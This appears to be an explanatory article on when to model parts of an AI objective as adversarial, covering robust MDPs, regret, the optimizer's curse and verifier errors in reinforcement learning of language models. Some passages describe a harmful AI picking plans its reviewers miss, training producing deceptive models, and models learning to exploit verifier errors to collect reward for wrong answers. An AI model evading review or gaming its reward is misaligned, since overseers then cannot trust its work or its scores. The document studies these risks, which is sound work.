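# Deciding which parts of an AI objective to treat as adversarial

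## What does it mean to treat part of an objective as adversarial?

The objective of an AI system that acts over many steps has several parts. The system collects a reward, must keep certain costs within limits, and acts in an environment that responds to its actions. The designer seldom knows all of these exactly, because the grader that assigns the reward makes mistakes, measurements of the costs are noisy, and there is little data on how the environment behaves. The designer must therefore assume something about the unknown values. A *random* (or stochastic) model assumes they follow stable probabilities, so good and bad luck average out. If the designer treats them as *adversarial* (or worst-case) instead, they may take any value in a stated set, including the worst one for the system. The two models can lead to opposite actions on the same data.

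### A delivery van as a decision problem

Take the software that routes an electric delivery van. The usual mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds up from a few ingredients. The *state* is the situation at one moment: where the van stands and which parcels are on board. An *action* is a choice open in that state, here the next road. The *dynamics* are the probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, since the van may get through or sit in a jam. Each move brings a *reward* $r$, here the payment for deliveries. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or odds over several actions. One working day makes an *episode*, after which the van starts again from the depot. With known payments and dynamics, the value of a policy is its expected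 total reward over the $L$ moves of an episode:

$$V(\pi; r, P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} r(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

Grand-Clément mostly assumes the process runs forever and multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite.

A *cost* adds up over the day as the reward does, but the system has to keep it within a limit. For the van, it could be battery charge, with a limit of 80 units a day. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) defines a policy as *feasible* if its expected total cost stays within the limit for every cost in the problem. A policy that uses 70 units on average has a *safety margin* of 10. If the policy that uses the least charge averages 50, the largest attainable margin is 30, which is called the *Slater margin*.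 When there are several costs, a policy's safety margin is the smallest of its margins across them. A system that is still learning must experiment, and a policy with a large margin leaves room for experiments that turn out to have a high cost.

A problem with only one state requires no planning ahead and is called a *bandit*, after the slot machine. In each round, the system picks one of several actions and observes the reward for that action only.

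### Random and adversarial components

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. In the stochastic setting, rewards and costs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. In the adversarial setting, an adversary may choose them arbitrarily, possibly based on what the learner has done so far.

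Treating part of an objective as adversarial often means only that the designer declines to assume stable statistics, which is how Stradi and colleagues use the term for rewards. Sometimes there is also a malicious opponent. One example in Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, is spam filtering, where spammers deliberately change their messages to get past the filter. Seldin treats weather and the outcomes of medical treatments as random because they are uncertain but not directed against the algorithm. The stock market is not directed against a small investor either, but Seldin counts it as adversarial because other investors would exploit any lasting regularity until it was gone.

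The system's own actions can also destroy this stability. Past data may predict congestion on a network link well, but the predictions stop holding once an algorithm reroutes traffic according to them. Seldin uses this case to show where guarantees based on fixed distributions fail. A fleet of vans that all follow the same traffic forecast would make it wrong within a morning. Exploitable reward errors have the same structure, since training can teach a system to trigger them.

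Planning against an adversary requires a statement of what the adversary may do. That statement is the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$: the collection of rewards, costs or dynamics that the designer regards as possible. The worst-case value of a policy is its value under the most harmful member of the set, and the *minimax policy* is the one whose worst-case value is highest:

$$\pi_{\text{minimax}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(r,P)\in\mathcal{U}} V(\pi; r,P).$$

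This formula suits a policy that has to be ready before it runs. A learner that gets many episodes needs another yardstick, because it can improve as it goes. The usual one is *regret*, the total shortfall against a comparison policy, most often the best single policy in hindsight:

$$R_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t(\pi)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t(\pi_t).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy the learner used in episode $t$, and $V_t$ is the value under that episode's reward, whether chance or the adversary produced it. When there are cost limits, Zuo and Stradi take the maximum only over feasible policies. A learner succeeds if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, since the average shortfall per episode then shrinks to zero.

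Regret and worst-case value measure different things. Low regret means the learner did about as well as the comparison policy could have done on the same sequence, even if both did badly. For example, if an adversary sets every reward to zero, every policy has zero regret, because the comparison policy would also have received nothing.

### A safe road and a risky one

Suppose the van can take one of two roads each day. The main road always gives a reward of 5. If the shortcut's reward is random, with a 0.9 probability of 10 and a 0.1 probability of 0, it averages 9. If an adversary chooses the reward instead, either 0 or 10, the worst case is 0.

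| | Shortcut is random | An adversary controls the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Take the main road | 5 | 5 |
| Take the shortcut | 9 | 0 |

A designer who models the shortcut as random sends the van down it, while one who models it as adversarial keeps the van on the main road. If the shortcut is actually random, treating it as adversarial loses 4 a day, because the van earns 5 instead of 9. If it is actually adversarial, treating it as random loses 5 a day, because the van earns nothing instead of 5.

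The two losses are close enough that the likelihood of an adversary decides the matter. Let $q$ be the probability that an adversary controls the shortcut. Taking the shortcut then earns $9(1-q)$ on average, and the main road is better when

$$9(1-q)<5,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\tfrac{4}{9}\approx 0.44.$$

More generally, with a safe payment $s$, a random average $m$ and a worst case $w$, the threshold is $(m-s)/(m-w)$, which falls as the safe payment rises. If the main road paid 8, a one-in-nine chance of an adversary would be enough to justify staying on it. If it paid 1, the chance would have to reach eight in nine.

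The minimax policy does not depend on $q$, so it takes the main road even if an adversary is very unlikely, as long as the uncertainty set contains one. This is useful if the designer has no credible estimate of $q$, but otherwise it wastes the information in that estimate. The calculation also assumes that losses simply add up. If a single zero could bankrupt the firm, the threshold would be much lower.

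### What the adversary knows and when it chooses

The 0 in the table comes from the harshest possible reading. How harsh a reading is depends mostly on whether the imagined adversary reacts to the system and how often it may choose.

An *oblivious* adversary fixes all its choices before the first round, while an *adaptive* one responds to the system's past actions. Regret has a clear meaning against an oblivious adversary, because the payments on the other road are what the van would have received there. Against an adaptive adversary they might not be, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show how badly the usual measure can then mislead. Translated to the van, their example is a customer who pays nothing for the rest of the contract if the van takes a particular road on day one, and pays in full otherwise. From day two on, both roads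 pay the same each day, so a van that took that road on day one has no regret by the usual measure, even though it has lost nearly everything it could have earned.

Arora and colleagues instead propose *policy regret*, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned had it followed the other course from the start, with the adversary reacting to that course. This measure is more accurate but harder to keep small. No bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against an adversary with unlimited memory, because one early mistake can reduce the learner's rewards in every later round. If the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than $m$. The adversary forgets earlier actions partway through the block, so most of what the learner observes there reflects the current action.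 For the ordinary bandit with a fixed number of actions, this reduces policy regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$.

How often the adversary chooses matters just as much. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a decision maker repeatedly returns to a fork. One branch gives a reward of 1, the other gives no reward, and both lead back to the fork. The adversary decides which branch gives the reward.

If the adversary chooses which branch pays once, before the start, the decision maker can toss a coin on the first visit, see whether the branch paid, and take the paying branch from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of about 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. If the adversary chooses again at every visit, without seeing the coin, past outcomes don't help predict which branch will pay. The decision maker can do no better than keep tossing, and the guarantee falls to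 about 2.37. If the adversary sees which branch the decision maker has taken before deciding whether it pays, it can hold the return at zero.

All three versions of the fork have the same possible payments, so the uncertainty set alone does not fully describe an adversary. The designer also has to specify when the adversary chooses and what it sees. It can choose once, which suits an unknown but constant fact such as the true quality of a road, or at every step, which suits a rival or a mechanism whose behaviour may change at any time.

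### One choice per component

So far the adversary has controlled one payment. A full decision problem has a reward, one or more costs, and dynamics, and the designer can model each differently. Zuo and Stradi combine adversarial and fixed parts in one problem. An adversary picks the losses (rewards with the sign reversed) at the start of each episode, while the costs come from a fixed unknown distribution and the next state follows fixed unknown dynamics. In the van example, customers could change their terms at will, battery use would vary with the weather, and traffic would have stable odds. Stradi and colleagues keep the adversarial reward and the fixed dynamics, but study both adversarial costs and costs drawn from a fixed distribution.

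A finer division is possible within the dynamics. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor assume that the outcomes of some state-action pairs are adversarial and the rest are random, and that the learner doesn't know which are which. Treating every pair as adversarial leads to a minimax policy that is too cautious if most pairs are random, while treating every pair as random can produce regret that grows in proportion to time. Lim and colleagues measure that regret against the standard a designer would want to meet, which is the minimax policy of a planner who knows exactly which pairs are adversarial and guards against only those.

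| Work | Reward | Costs | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and Stradi | adversarial | random | random |
| Stradi and colleagues | adversarial | random or adversarial | random |
| Lim and colleagues | known | none | random in some places, adversarial in others |
| Grand-Clément, main model | known | none | adversarial, chosen once |

If the designer treats both the reward and the dynamics as adversarial and gives each its own uncertainty set, the adversary may combine the worst payment with the worst traffic, even if the two never occur together. Grand-Clément therefore allows a joint set of reward–dynamics pairs, which can rule out such combinations.

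### Between random and adversarial

Each component can also be treated as more or less adversarial, most simply by changing the size of the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément describes sets that contain all dynamics within a distance $\epsilon$ of the observed frequencies, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are more observations. Suppose the van's records put the shortcut's success rate at 0.9, give or take $\epsilon$. The shortcut's worst-case average is then $10(0.9-\epsilon)$, which beats the main road as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.4. A worst-case planner with records that accurate takes the shortcut, just as the planner who trusts averages does.

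Other intermediate models limit how the adversary can behave over time. Seldin mentions environments whose probabilities drift slowly, and Arora and colleagues consider an adversary with a short memory. Under *corruption*, an adversary may alter an otherwise random component, but only up to a fixed total amount.

The *contamination model* mixes the two assumptions directly. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) takes it over from robust statistics, citing a 1965 paper by Huber that used it for detection problems, and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to problems with costs. If $p$ is the ordinary distribution over next states, the uncertainty set contains every mixture

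$$(1-\delta)\,p+\delta\,q',$$

where $q'$ may be any distribution at all. With probability $1-\delta$ the next state follows the usual odds, and with probability $\delta$ the adversary decides. Setting $\delta=0$ gives the random model and $\delta=1$ the fully adversarial one.

If a trip down the shortcut can end in one of two states, "paid 10" or "paid 0", the adversary will make every trip it controls end in "paid 0". The worst-case average is then $9(1-\delta)$, and the minimax policy leaves the shortcut once $\delta$ exceeds 4/9. This is the same threshold as before, because the arithmetic is the same. Earlier, 4/9 was the designer's degree of belief that an adversary controlled the shortcut at all, whereas here the designer assumes there is an adversary and 4/9 is the share of trips it controls.

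## When is a worst-case assumption justified?

The threshold of 4/9 for leaving the shortcut helps only a designer who can estimate how likely an adversary is. People often assume the worst without such an estimate, for reasons that may have nothing to do with an adversary. Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. The post is about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, but most of the reasons apply equally well to a delivery van.

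### Reasons for assuming the worst

The most literal reason to assume the worst case is that something is optimising against the designer. Suppose an AI with harmful aims proposes plans, and ten clever people search them for hidden traps. If the reviewers catch 99% of harmful plans, a harmful plan that came up by accident would get through one time in a hundred. But an AI that can work out what the reviewers miss will propose a plan from the remaining 1% every time. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small fraction of possible actions are disastrous.

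A worst-case assumption can also rest on the belief that most of the available options are bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that more paths lead training to a deceptive model than to a robustly well-behaved one. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its training error, is not optimizing for harm, so if half the policies it could reach were safe, the designer would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The assumption therefore depends on how common the bad options are, whereas against an opponent it depends on whether there are any that the opponent can find. Shlegeris had confused the two cases until just before writing the post.

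Cryptographers assume the worst for a third reason, generality. They design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper, because a method that is secure against such an eavesdropper is also secure in every milder situation. For any policy, the worst value over an uncertainty set is at most the average value under any distribution on that set, so a policy that is good enough in the worst case is also good enough on average.

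Effort may also matter most in the hard cases. Shlegeris assumes that the chance of success rises along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as more safety work is done. The benefit of a little more work is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of disaster. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, a 25-fold difference. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than the ones they expect, while someone who thinks it nearly certain should work on more optimistic ones. In a comment under the post, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that the 50% cases aren't necessarily the best ones to work on, since the 10% cases may be easier to improve and other people may already be working on the 50% ones.

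Finally, many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial risk. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. At 0.1% each it would be under 10%, so the argument depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows. The post also credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that people's plans are generally too optimistic, which is a reason to lower every forecast a little.

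These reasons call for different answers when a critic objects that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| An opponent is optimising against the designer | The action is strange, but something is selecting for it. The critic must show that nothing is, or that no bad action exists which an opponent could find. |
| Most options are bad | It is about as likely as claimed, so the argument should be about the actual odds. |
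| The designer wants a general solution | Perhaps, but a solution would work whatever the facts turn out to be, and nobody has shown that the assumption makes the problem impossible. |
| Effort counts for most in hard cases | It is worse than expected, and work on it makes the most difference. |
| Many small failures add up | This one probably won't happen, but it is still worth removing along with the others. |

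One reader complained under the post that the list has no clear common thread. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris quotes, provides most of that thread by distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to focus on the cases where they do. The first two rows of the table are beliefs about the world. The other three are about where to focus effort, and a person can accept them while expecting everything to go well.

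Only the opponent in the first row reacts to what the system does. If most options are bad, a random model with suitably bad odds is enough. For example, a shortcut that is jammed nine days in ten averages 1, so the van avoids it without any worst-case reasoning. A designer who assumes the worst for the sake of generality can shrink the uncertainty set if the minimax policy gives up too much, and accept a less general solution. This doesn't work against a real opponent, because shrinking the set doesn't limit what the opponent can do.

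### Choosing which part gets the worst case

The reply about generality holds only if the pessimistic assumption leaves the problem solvable. Steinhardt thinks it usually doesn't. By the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average over all the ways unseen examples might turn out. If they can turn out in any way at all, past data is no guide to them. Another commenter concluded that every method is then minimax-optimal, because all have the same terrible worst case, so the criterion no longer helps to choose between them. Regret is less vulnerable to this problem because the comparison policy faces the same bad sequence.

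The best worst-case result may still be unacceptable, so it doesn't help much that a policy which is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average. If the delivery firm needs 8 a day to survive, the main road's guaranteed 5 is not enough. Steinhardt ran into this problem while working on a competition to build a classifier that withstands inputs designed to fool it, and failed completely.

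Steinhardt's alternative is to assume the worst about one facet of the environment and make ordinary statistical assumptions about the rest. His doctoral thesis, *Robust learning*, does this for contaminated data. It gives algorithms that tolerate outliers as long as certain moments of the data (averages such as the variance) stay within bounds. In the comment, he gave the example of an earlier paper on a harder problem. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) estimates how often a classifier is wrong on new, unlabelled data that may look nothing like the training data.

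This is impossible without assumptions, since the true labels could be anything. Steinhardt and Liang assume that each input splits into three parts, or *views*, which are independent of one another once the true label is known, and that the loss is a sum of one term per view. They don't need to assume that the new data resembles the old, that the classifier performs well, or that the data follows a particular family of distributions, such as bell curves.

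A simplified case shows how three views can stand in for labels. Let three classifiers, one per view, each answer yes or no. Classifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whatever the true answer, and $c_i=2a_i-1$ measures its edge over guessing. If $g_{ij}$ is the rate at which classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree, independence gives $2g_{ij}-1=c_ic_j$, and therefore

$$c_1=\sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}.$$

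Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The formula gives $c_1=\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24}=0.8$, so the first classifier is right 90% of the time. This calculation uses no labels. Three classifiers that are mostly wrong would agree just as often, so the method must assume they are better than guessing. The full method handles many classes and graded losses the same way, by solving for the unknown accuracies from averages of products of the views.

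The method can fail when classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose the first two classifiers in this example make some of their mistakes together and therefore agree on 84% of inputs, while everything else stays the same. The formula now puts the first classifier's error rate at 2.4%, although the true rate is still 10%, because it counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

The paper's experiments avoid this trouble because the three views are independent. Steinhardt and Liang built each test image from three different images of the same digit in a standard handwritten set, taking every third pixel from each. The error estimates stayed accurate as they dimmed the images by increasing amounts. Using the method to retrain the classifier on the unlabelled images gave much better results than leaving it alone when the dimming was heavy, but worse results when it was slight, so even with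 independent views, guarding against a change can make a classifier worse if little has changed.

The paper calls the three-view assumption its most restrictive part. In the later comment, Steinhardt wrote more bluntly that the statistical assumptions were not really reasonable and that the method was far too brittle in practice. Making a worst-case assumption about one part of a problem therefore does not guarantee robustness. Here the weak point was an independence assumption, in the part that the designer had treated as well behaved.

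### Adversarial pressure without an opponent

Training selects on a measured score, which may differ from what the designer wants. Shlegeris's remark that gradient descent isn't trying to hurt anyone leaves this out. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a system's own learning can create adversarial pressure even without an opponent.

One of its examples is an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations did have fewer offspring, but in others the insects developed more slowly, or the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. In another example, the designer of a tabletop game wants long tactical battles, but the players discover that the rules let them combine bread, garlic and a beginner's healing potion into a bomb that kills the final boss. In both cases there were several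 ways to get the result, and the search found ones that neither Wade nor the game's designer had thought of, even though the insects and the players weren't working against anyone.

The general argument is that a better learner is more likely to expose a false safety assumption, so a designer who relies on one would be safer with a worse learner. If the assumption is true, no amount of search will break it. On this account, a situation is already adversarial if the designer has reason to wish the system were less capable.

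A commenter objected that a false assumption can do harm without the system detecting it, as in a badly designed reactor, and that a system may detect one and do nothing about it. Both points seem right, and they narrow the claim. Search puts pressure on an assumption when breaking it raises the score used to select the system. The weather on the van's route does not react to the van, but the planner's estimates for a thousand routes contain errors, and picking the route with the best estimate tends to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is.

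### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose $n$ options all have the same true value $\mu$, and the planner scores option $i$ at $\mu+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the planner picks the option with the highest score, which averages $\mu+\mathbb{E}[\max_i\varepsilon_i]$ even though the option's true value is $\mu$.

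With three options the top score overstates its option by 0.85 standard deviations, and with 30 by about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For 1,000 options, a simulation in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) puts the figure at about 3.2. There is also a short proof of an upper limit, which Su Jianlin (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, sets out. For any $t>0$,

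$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i\varepsilon_i]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_i\varepsilon_i}\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big]=n\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first step uses the convexity of the exponential, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all terms. Taking logarithms and choosing $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i\varepsilon_i]\le\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is 3.7 for $n=1{,}000$.

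Blind search over normal errors is a weak adversary because the limit grows very slowly with the number of options. The planner would have to compare at least $e^{50}$ options, or about $5\times10^{21}$, for the search to overstate the winner's score by 10 on average, while an opponent free to add 10 to any score could do so directly.

The case for a worst-case assumption is strong if large errors are rare but do occur. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a score that is too high by 10 and the rest have no error. A planner who looks at ten equally good options will probably never see an inflated score. One who looks at 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose that option. Training can arrive at such an option in fewer trials because it repeats whatever scored well, which is why exploitable errors in the rewards of language models are dangerous.

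The figure of 3.2 depends on several conditions:

- **The error must persist.** If the planner scores the winner a second time and the error is redrawn, the new score is right on average. Averaging 100 independent scores for every option before choosing cuts the overstatement to 0.32. Neither step helps if the scorer makes the same mistake about the same option every time.
- **The errors must differ between options.** An error common to all of them raises every score equally and does not affect the choice. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement halves to 1.6.
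- **The options must be close in true value.** Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their article, give figures for three options whose true values lie a distance $\Delta$ apart. The overstatement falls from 0.85 at $\Delta=0$ to 0.54 at $\Delta=1$ and 0.07 at $\Delta=3$. The original article had 0.22 at $\Delta=1$, because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than its discoverers first thought.

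The effect can still be sizeable when the options are unequal. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal ran 10,000 simulations of choosing a top charity from noisy estimates and found that the winner's estimate was typically about 25% too high.

When all the options are equally good, the planner gets less than expected but loses nothing by the choice. Choices get worse when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine have labels between 36 and 60, each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins, five fewer than the accurately labeled box.

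Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes this as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If true values vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau$ and the errors have standard deviation 1, the corrected estimate is the score times $\tau^2/(\tau^2+1)$. With $\tau=1$, a score of 3.2 becomes 1.6. A noisy score shrinks more than a precise one, so the correction can change the ranking, as it should with the boxes. The correction is only as good as the prior and the assumed size of the errors, which several commenters found unsatisfying. If both are roughly right, the planner can handle the pressure from its own search while still modeling the errors as random.

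### Chance hazards and strategic ones

Confusing chance with an opponent also leads to protecting the wrong things. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, asked how to divide a limited budget among sites that face either accidents or an attacker. The best policy against accidents concentrates the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect, while the best policy against an attacker spreads the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy divides the budget proportionally, as is common practice.

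Suppose the delivery firm has two depots and expects one fire a year. A fire would do damage of 10 at depot A and 6 at depot B. The firm can buy six units of sprinklers, each of which lowers the damage at its depot by 1. (*A two-resource allocation algorithm*, by Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, also uses a straight-line reduction like this.) Accidental fires start at B four times out of five, while an arsonist looks at where the sprinklers are and burns whichever depot will suffer more damage.

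| Sprinklers at A and B | Average damage from an accidental fire | Damage from arson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 and 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.75 and 2.25 (in proportion to possible damage) | 4.25 | 6.25 |

If fires are accidental, a unit at B saves 0.8 on average and a unit at A saves only 0.2, so all the units should go to B. But that leaves A unprotected against an arsonist. The best defence against arson makes the two depots equally unattractive to the arsonist, but it more than doubles the average damage from accidents. The proportional split is not the best choice against either accidents or arson.

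If the fire is arson with probability $q$, the best plan switches from the first row to the second once $q$ passes 3/8. The firm cannot estimate $q$ by counting past fires at each depot, because an arsonist's choice of depot depends on where the sprinklers were. A similar problem arises in repairing a faulty scoring rule. If its errors come up by chance, the designer should fix the ones that do the most damage on average, which favours fixing frequent errors. If training steers the model towards them, even a rare error may be the next one exploited, and its frequency before training is a poor guide to its frequency afterwards.

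## What happens when exploitable reward errors are modelled as random noise?

Language models are well suited to comparing random errors in a scoring rule with exploitable ones, because researchers can train the same model on the same questions several times and change only the errors. Random errors mostly just slow training, and a designer who assumes all errors are random will expect little else. But if a model can learn to trigger the errors, it may end up getting almost every answer wrong while the scoring rule keeps rewarding it.

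### How a verifier trains a language model

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The model writes several answers to a question, a *verifier* gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The verifier may compare a final number with an answer key or run a program against tests. It may also be another language model that judges the answers.

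The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

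*DeepSeekMath* noted that training methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, but verifiers are often unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key but written differently. Each rejection of a right answer is a *false negative*. Language models that act as judges are prone to *false positives*, in which a wrong answer is rewarded, and some approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

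### The case for treating errors as noise

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate, and suppose that neither depends on what the model writes. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, $J$, can guide training. A perfect verifier gives $J=1$. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers ($a=0.2$) and rejects 30% of right ones ($b=0.3$), right answers receive 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so $J=0.5$ and the errors have halved the signal.

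The halving is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that after the division, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma(p)$, where $p$ is the share of wrong answers and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With these error rates, the gap on a question that the model gets wrong half the time is 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect verifier. On a question that it gets wrong nine times in ten, the gap is 1.15 instead of 3.33, or about a third as large.

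Rad and colleagues then treat each question as a bandit whose actions are different ways of answering. In the simplest case, with one right way and one wrong way, the share of wrong answers changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other factor on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At $J=0$ there is no systematic change. Random errors therefore affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as $J$ stays positive. The result assumes unlimited training and a model that sometimes gets the question right at the start. It also assumes no KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point and makes training settle at an intermediate error rate.

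To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs and flipped the verifier's verdicts at chosen rates.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
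| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ predicts the direction in every row. The claim about where the runs end up remains open, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind.

The run with false positives did worse than the run with false negatives, though both had $J=0.3$. The formula for the lead can explain this difference. On a question that the model solves 13% of the time, the lead is 1.55 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives, because a reward stands out more when few answers get one. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear late in training, but by their own formulas this effect should favour the run with false positives.

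### How much random error can training tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found what looks like an even greater tolerance. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the reward of every answer, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose from about 5% to a best of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which makes $J$ zero.

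Llama-3.1-8B did much worse under the same treatment. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, its score on MATH-500 fell to zero. $J$ was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute the result to Llama's weaker reasoning.

Another of their experiments weakens Qwen's success as evidence about noise. They stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to", and it still reached 70.21%. Training seems to have brought out skills that Qwen already had, and doing that takes much less guidance than teaching new ones.

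Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

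Even random errors can do lasting damage under ordinary training conditions. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri's runs lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, but omitted the usual limit on how far one update can move the model. The damage also depends on whether errors affect single answers or whole groups. Lv and colleagues expected flips of single answers to be nearly harmless, but in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, also in the survey, flipping 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

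Performance in the run that rewarded phrases peaked and then fell. The model began to revisit its reasoning repeatedly, sometimes after finding the right answer, and ran out of space before giving a final answer. Lv and colleagues had added a penalty for repeated text to stop the model from just reciting the rewarded phrases, but the penalty did not catch these long re-examinations. A constant $J$ cannot describe a reward that a model can learn to collect in this way.

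### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Errors are *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. A model cannot influence the rate of random errors, but it can learn to produce or avoid the features that cause systematic ones. As it does, the rates $a$ and $b$ change, so a $J$ measured at the start of training may soon be out of date.

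The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, for example $332.419-993.538+740.756$. A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers could corrupt the reward used for training and still track how often the model was right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. Before training, both models answered correctly about 20% of the time.

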